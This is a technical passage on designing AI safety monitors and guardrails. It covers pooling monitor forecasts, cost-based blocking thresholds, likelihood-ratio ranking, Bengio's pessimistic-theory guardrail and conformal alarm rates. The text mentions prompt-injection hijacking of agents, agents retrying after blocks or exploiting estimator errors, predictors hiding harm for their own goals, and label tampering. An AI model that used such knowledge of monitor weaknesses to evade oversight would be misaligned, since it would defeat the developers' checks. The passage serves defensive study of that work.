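The first monitor loses most of its influence each time the system blocks a harmful output, and regains it only when the system releases one. In the long run, the system releases about a third of the harmful outputs, although the first monitor recognised all of them. The regret bound still holds, but only for the recorded outcomes, which are wrong.

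No forecast of what will actually happen can be right here, because a high forecast gets the output blocked, which prevents the harm, and a low forecast lets the harm happen. The monitors should instead forecast whether an output would do harm if released, and graders should label blocked outputs on the same basis. To label an agent's blocked action, the grader may have to run it in an isolated copy of the system or rely on judgement. The developer could also release a random share of blocked outputs to see what happens, but only if the possible harm is mild.

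Rate forecasts have the same problem. If a replay predicts 100 harmful outputs per 100,000 and the developer fixes the cause before release, an observed rate of 10 per 100,000 doesn't show that the forecast was ten times too high. The developer should leave that category of output out when updating the replay's weight, or make a new forecast for the corrected model and score that instead.

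## From a pooled forecast to an alarm or a block

A pooled forecast estimates the chance that an output will cause harm, but the developer still has to decide how high that chance must be before blocking the output. It makes sense to block an output with even a 1% chance of harm if the harm would be very severe. Because the forecast may be wrong, a cautious developer may want to assume a higher chance of harm than the best estimate.

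### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose that releasing a harmful output costs M, blocking a harmless one costs F, and the forecast probability of harm is p. Releasing the output has an expected cost of pM and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, so blocking is cheaper when

p > F/(F + M)

The threshold for blocking is a 1% probability of harm if a missed harm is as bad as 99 needless blocks, and 0.01% if it is as bad as 9,999.

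With thresholds this low, the choice of pool can change the decision. Suppose A, B and C forecast the chance that a kind of action by a coding agent, such as deleting a folder, does harm. If a missed harm is 5,000 times as bad as a needless block, the threshold is about 2 in 10,000. A monitor using the linear pool, which gives 3.7 in 10,000, would block the action, while one using the logarithmic pool, which gives 1 in 10,000, would allow it.

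An agent may also react to a block, for example by trying again in a different way. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adds this to the rule. Let G be the amount by which future costs are higher after a block than after a release. Blocking is then worthwhile when

pM − (1 − p)F ≥ G

When M = 1,000, F = 1 and G = 0, the threshold is about 1 in 1,000. If retries add an expected loss of 2, G is 2 and the threshold rises to about 3 in 1,000. If a block ends a session that an attacker has taken over, G is negative and the threshold falls.

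Ray tested two such gates on an agent that attackers tried to hijack with hidden instructions. Over 949 episodes, the stricter gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls and cut task completion from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the more lenient gate, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking changed what the agent did next, although ordinary variation between runs might explain some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate. A developer therefore can't work out a gate's effect just by scoring old traffic.

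Weighing a missed harm against a needless delay can also set the standard for releasing a whole model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this comparison to calculate how much testing the decision requires. Suppose a developer thinks harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely, and will release the model only if the odds favour the lower rate by 10 to 1. This would take about 4,600 test prompts with no harmful replies. Even if the lower rate is correct, the chance of such a clean result is only about 10%. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one well-known benchmark, would move the odds only from even to about 1.3 to 1.

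### Ranking outputs when there are several monitors

A developer with several monitors can rank outputs by their *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the monitors' scores are if the output is harmful than if it is harmless. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson theorem to show that, for any given miss rate, blocking the outputs with the highest ratios gives the fewest false blocks of any way of combining the same scores. The result assumes that blocking doesn't change later outputs.

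For example, suppose a monitor that is cheap to run flags 80% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, while one that is expensive to run flags 60% and 0.1%. If their evidence is independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 outputs, 10 of them harmful.

| Flagged by | Likelihood ratio | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors | 9,600 | 4.8 | 5 |
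| Expensive monitor only | 126 | 1.2 | 95 |
| Cheap monitor only | 6.4 | 3.2 | 4,995 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.8 | 94,895 |

If reviewers can read the 106 top-ranked outputs, they see everything the expensive monitor flagged and find 6 of the 10 harms. If the developer ranked outputs only by their number of flags, an output with one flag would rank the same whichever monitor raised it. Reviewers would then find about 4.9 harms, because most outputs with a single flag are the cheap monitor's false alarms.

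The ranking also fits the cost rule, because the odds of harm are the base odds times the likelihood ratio. When only the cheap monitor flags an output, the odds are about 1 to 1,560. A developer who considers a missed harm 1,000 times worse than a needless block should release the output. If harm became twice as common, the odds would be about 1 to 780 and the developer should block it, even though neither monitor had changed.

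Running the expensive monitor on every output may cost too much. If the developer runs it only on the outputs that the cheap monitor flags, it checks 5% of the traffic and still catches 4.8 of the 6 harms it would catch by checking everything. On a random 5% of outputs, it would catch 0.3.

These numbers assume that the monitors are independent. If the cheap monitor also flagged every harmless output that the expensive one flagged, the ratio for a double flag would be 480 instead of 9,600. The developer should measure how often both monitors flag the same harmless output, and this requires only harmless examples. Measuring the overlap on harmful outputs is harder because there are so few.

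### Penalising underestimates more

The developer may also want to choose forecasters by a score that treats underestimates as worse than overestimates. Parulekar and Liu propose such a score. If q is the true probability and p is the forecast, the loss is

∫ (t − q)/(t + s)ᵏ dt, from t = q to t = p

The integral adds up the distance from the truth at every value between q and p, and gives more weight to values near zero. A larger k makes this weighting steeper, so underestimates are penalized more. The small constant s keeps the loss finite when the forecast is zero. Parulekar and Liu then multiply the loss by qᵏ⁻², so that an error by a given factor counts about the same for common and rare events.

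The table shows this loss when B's forecast of 1 in 10,000 is correct and s is 1 in 10 million, a value that follows their rule of thumb for errors of up to a factor of ten.

| k | A (ten times too low) | C (ten times too high) | Forecast of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 59 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 993 |

For rare events, k = 1 is almost the same as log loss, which is why C has a higher log loss than A. At k = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor produce about the same loss. Parulekar and Liu suggest values between 1.7 and 2.2 for monitoring products and between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. At k = 3, A's loss is about 100 times C's.

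Changing k can reverse a ranking of estimators. Parulekar and Liu compared their estimator of rare outputs with Wu and Hilton's activation method, which tends to overestimate. At k = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's estimator did better on two of the three small models and tied on the third. At k = 2, Wu and Hilton's method did better because most of its errors were overestimates, which the score penalizes less than underestimates. A published ranking is therefore of little use to a developer who weighs the two kinds of error differently from the score used to produce it.

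This loss doesn't reward exaggeration, because it is a proper scoring rule for every k. It helps the developer choose between imperfect forecasters, but the developer still needs a threshold for acting on their forecasts.

### Acting on a plausible pessimistic theory

Another approach is to make the forecast itself pessimistic. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate it with a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If all the theories fit the data equally well, the average forecast could be low even when the correct member predicts harm. Using the committee's highest forecast of harm avoids this, because it can't be lower than the correct member's.

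Some theories fit the data better than others, so the method considers only the plausible ones. It rests on these premises:

1. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and every theory gives it a probability for each possible action.
2. The list of theories includes the true one, with a starting weight above zero.
3. Bayes' theorem updates the weights as data arrive, as in exponential weights under log loss.
4. The system can calculate the weights and search for the pessimistic theory before each action.

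If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and no two theories are identical, the true theory eventually has the largest weight. The method then picks the theory with the highest product of weight and forecast harm. Let w* and h* be the true theory's weight and forecast, and let w and h be those of the chosen theory. Once w* is the largest weight,

w*h ≥ wh ≥ w*h*

and dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*. The chosen theory's forecast is therefore at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't say how much data this takes.

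Real data are rarely independent, because an agent's earlier actions affect what it sees next. Without independence, the true theory may never have the largest weight, but it is unlikely to lose most of its starting weight. Bengio and colleagues show that the inverse of its weight behaves like the gambler's money in an e-process, so the chance that the weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ.

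For such data, the method ranks the theories from highest weight to lowest. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest forecast among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ this forecast is never below the true probability of harm.

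If the theories are A, B and C, with equal starting weights and δ = 5%, α must be below 1/60. The table uses α = 0.016 and the weights calculated earlier by Bayesian updating.

| Actions so far | Linear pool | Theories kept | Pessimistic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,700 | A, B, C | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5,000 harmless | 1 in 20,000 | A, B | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5,000 harmless, then 1 harmful | 1 in 6,000 | A, B, C | 1 in 1,000 |

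With the threshold of 2 in 10,000, the linear pool and the pessimistic forecast lead to the same decisions in the first two rows. After the harmful action, the agent could still delete folders under the linear pool but not under the pessimistic forecast.

If the weights are right and losses simply add up, the linear pool gives the lowest expected loss, and using the pessimistic forecast with the same threshold adds caution that the threshold already includes. The pessimistic forecast makes more sense when the developer doesn't trust the starting weights or can't tolerate being wrong about all the actions at once. If C is right, every deletion is ten times as risky as B predicts, so the losses won't average out over many deletions.

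The method has another advantage when someone could tamper with the labels. One theory may predict harm while another predicts only *recorded* harm, and both fit the data equally well until the recording fails. If the method keeps both theories, it can block a harmful action that leaves no record. A pool would average the two forecasts and might let the action through.

### What α did in the bandit experiment

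Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated *bandit*, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten options had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determined which features added to the average reward. The 1,024 possible rules were the theories. A reward above a certain level made the bandit explode, which ended the game and counted as harm. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and the team ran 10,000 games for each setting.

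When α was close to 1, the method considered few theories, rejected few actions and often let the bandit explode. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but reward was low. At values in between, it performed much like the linear pool, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

With 1,024 equally weighted theories, the theorem's 95% guarantee holds only if α is below about 0.00005, so it probably doesn't cover the settings that gave the agent useful freedom. The experiment confirms that α controls caution, but it doesn't show that the method offers a better balance between safety and reward than the linear pool.

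The limit on each action's risk should also account for the number of actions. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. Taking a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

### Objections to the pessimistic method

The most serious objection is that the true theory may not be on the list. If the real rate of harm is 1 in 100, C is the closest of the three theories, but its forecast is still ten times too low. Bengio and colleagues also give an example in which the weights never settle. If one theory gives a coin a 70% chance of heads, another gives it 30%, and the coin is fair, each theory will at times have nearly all the weight.

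In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio replies that the list could include every theory that can be written in some language, with shorter theories getting more weight. The list would then contain the correct theory, or at least the best one that people could construct from existing ideas. But each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, and α has to shrink in proportion. If the true theory starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². The method would then keep C on the list for about 73,000 harmless actions, compared with about 3,600 in the example above. This delay is tolerable when the data can separate the theories, but an alarming theory that predicts the same data as the others would stay on the list forever.

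Another objection is that nobody can calculate the weights of all these theories. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* answers that neural networks can estimate them, and that in the long run, as computing power grows, the estimates can approach the exact weights even with limited data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating their weights. They also leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the estimator's mistakes.

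The method may also block harmless actions, since some simple theory that fits the data may wrongly predict harm. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Better monitors would help too. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves that a related method with a safe default action needs less caution when the overseer's signal separates harmful actions from harmless ones more clearly.

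A relative threshold is another possible remedy. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example in which the best available action has a 75% chance of avoiding an unsafe state. An absolute threshold of 60% allows only actions with at least a 60% chance, whereas a relative threshold of 60% allows any action with at least 60% of the best action's chance, which is 45% here. If the best action had only a 50% chance, the absolute threshold would block every action. The relative threshold would still allow the best one, which is acceptable only if stopping is impossible or just as dangerous.

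### LawZero's later work

LawZero, a non-profit where Bengio now leads research, is developing an AI predictor to serve as a guardrail for other systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a relative rule under which the guardrail withholds one of the predictor's answers if giving it would raise the log odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answer.

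A limit of 2.3, for example, allows the odds to rise about tenfold. This treats an increase from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million the same as an increase from 1% to 9%, although the second adds far more expected harm. A developer who cares about expected harm would also need an absolute limit.

The main theorem in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) addresses a different danger, that training could produce a predictor that hides harm in pursuit of its own goals. According to the theorem, this is unlikely if certain assumptions about training hold. The theorem measures safety against what an ideal reasoner would believe given the data, so it doesn't cover harms that the data fail to reveal. The paper notes that the argument is not an absolute guarantee and leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. It sets requirements for preparing the training data but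 doesn't provide a finished algorithm, so there are no measured rates of missed harms or needless blocks to compare with those of a pooled forecast.

### Alarms with a guaranteed error rate

If the developer can't quantify the harm from errors or doesn't trust the forecasts to be calibrated, it can choose an acceptable error rate and use labelled examples to find a threshold that meets it. Schirmer and colleagues do this for a monitor that reads a conversation or reasoning as the model produces it. At each step, the monitor gives a probability that the output is safe, and the alarm sounds the first time that probability falls below a threshold λ.

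To limit false alarms to a share ε of safe conversations, the simpler version chooses the highest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) × (observed false alarm rate) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe conversations in the labelled examples. With 999 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, the threshold can rise until it causes 49 false alarms. The false alarm rate on new conversations is then at most 5%, averaged over the possible sets of examples. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit for all but a small share of those sets. At 90% confidence, it would allow about 37 false alarms in this example.

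Both versions need labelled examples that resemble live traffic, but neither needs a calibrated monitor. A poor monitor will still meet the limit on false alarms, but it will miss more harm.

The guarantee covers a whole conversation, however many times the monitor checks it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that false alarms add up quickly when the limit applies to each check separately. With a 5% false alarm rate per check, a safe task with 20 independent checks has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring several flags in a row allows a more sensitive threshold, but it may not give an earlier warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compared alarms that required 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens, all with a 5% false alarm rate, and found that requiring more tokens did not make the first alarm come earlier.

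Schirmer and colleagues compared their thresholds with two versions of e-valuator, a sequential test that learns how scores usually develop in safe and unsafe outputs and raises an alarm when the evidence that an output is unsafe is strong enough. They used mathematical solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B, conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, and a set of harmful and harmless single replies.

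The simple thresholds did about as well as the sequential tests and raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the wrong mathematical solutions. One version of e-valuator caught the most wrong solutions when the limit on false alarms was low, but its false-alarm rate exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. The other version caught the most harm in the conversations, while the simple thresholds caught the most in the single replies.

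The quality of the monitor made a larger difference. Alarms based on a monitor trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful single replies, while those based on Llama Guard caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations. For Mistral's solutions, using the model's own confidence in its words instead of a specialised monitor saved computing time, but the share of errors caught fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false alarm rate of about 30%.

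When harm is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones, so the developer should consider the base rate and the reviewers' time when choosing the limit.

Schirmer and colleagues' method can instead limit missed harms, using the same formula with harmful examples and choosing the lowest λ that meets the limit. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1%, the developer needs at least 99 harmful examples, even if the monitor catches all of them. Collecting these is hard when harms are rare. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, finding 99 would take about 990,000 randomly chosen outputs.

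Ray calibrated 23 AI judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them harmful, using half of the data at a time. Each half contained only 17 or 18 harmful examples, but a 5% limit on misses requires at least 19, so every judge's threshold blocked every instruction. With a 10% limit, one of the better judges missed only 1% of the harmful instructions but still blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

*CORA* (2026), a method for agents that operate mobile phones, limits a different quantity, the share of all actions that are both harmful and carried out. This makes sense when harmful actions are common. If only 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, the method can meet a 1% limit without blocking anything.

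Schirmer and colleagues leave combining several signals to future work, but their method already accepts any score, including a pooled forecast. The developer would have to learn the pool's weights on one set of labels and set the threshold on another, because a threshold set on the same labels would look better than it is. The weights would also have to stay fixed afterwards. If exponential weights keep changing during use, the pooled scores no longer resemble those used to set the threshold, and the developer has to reset the threshold with new labels.
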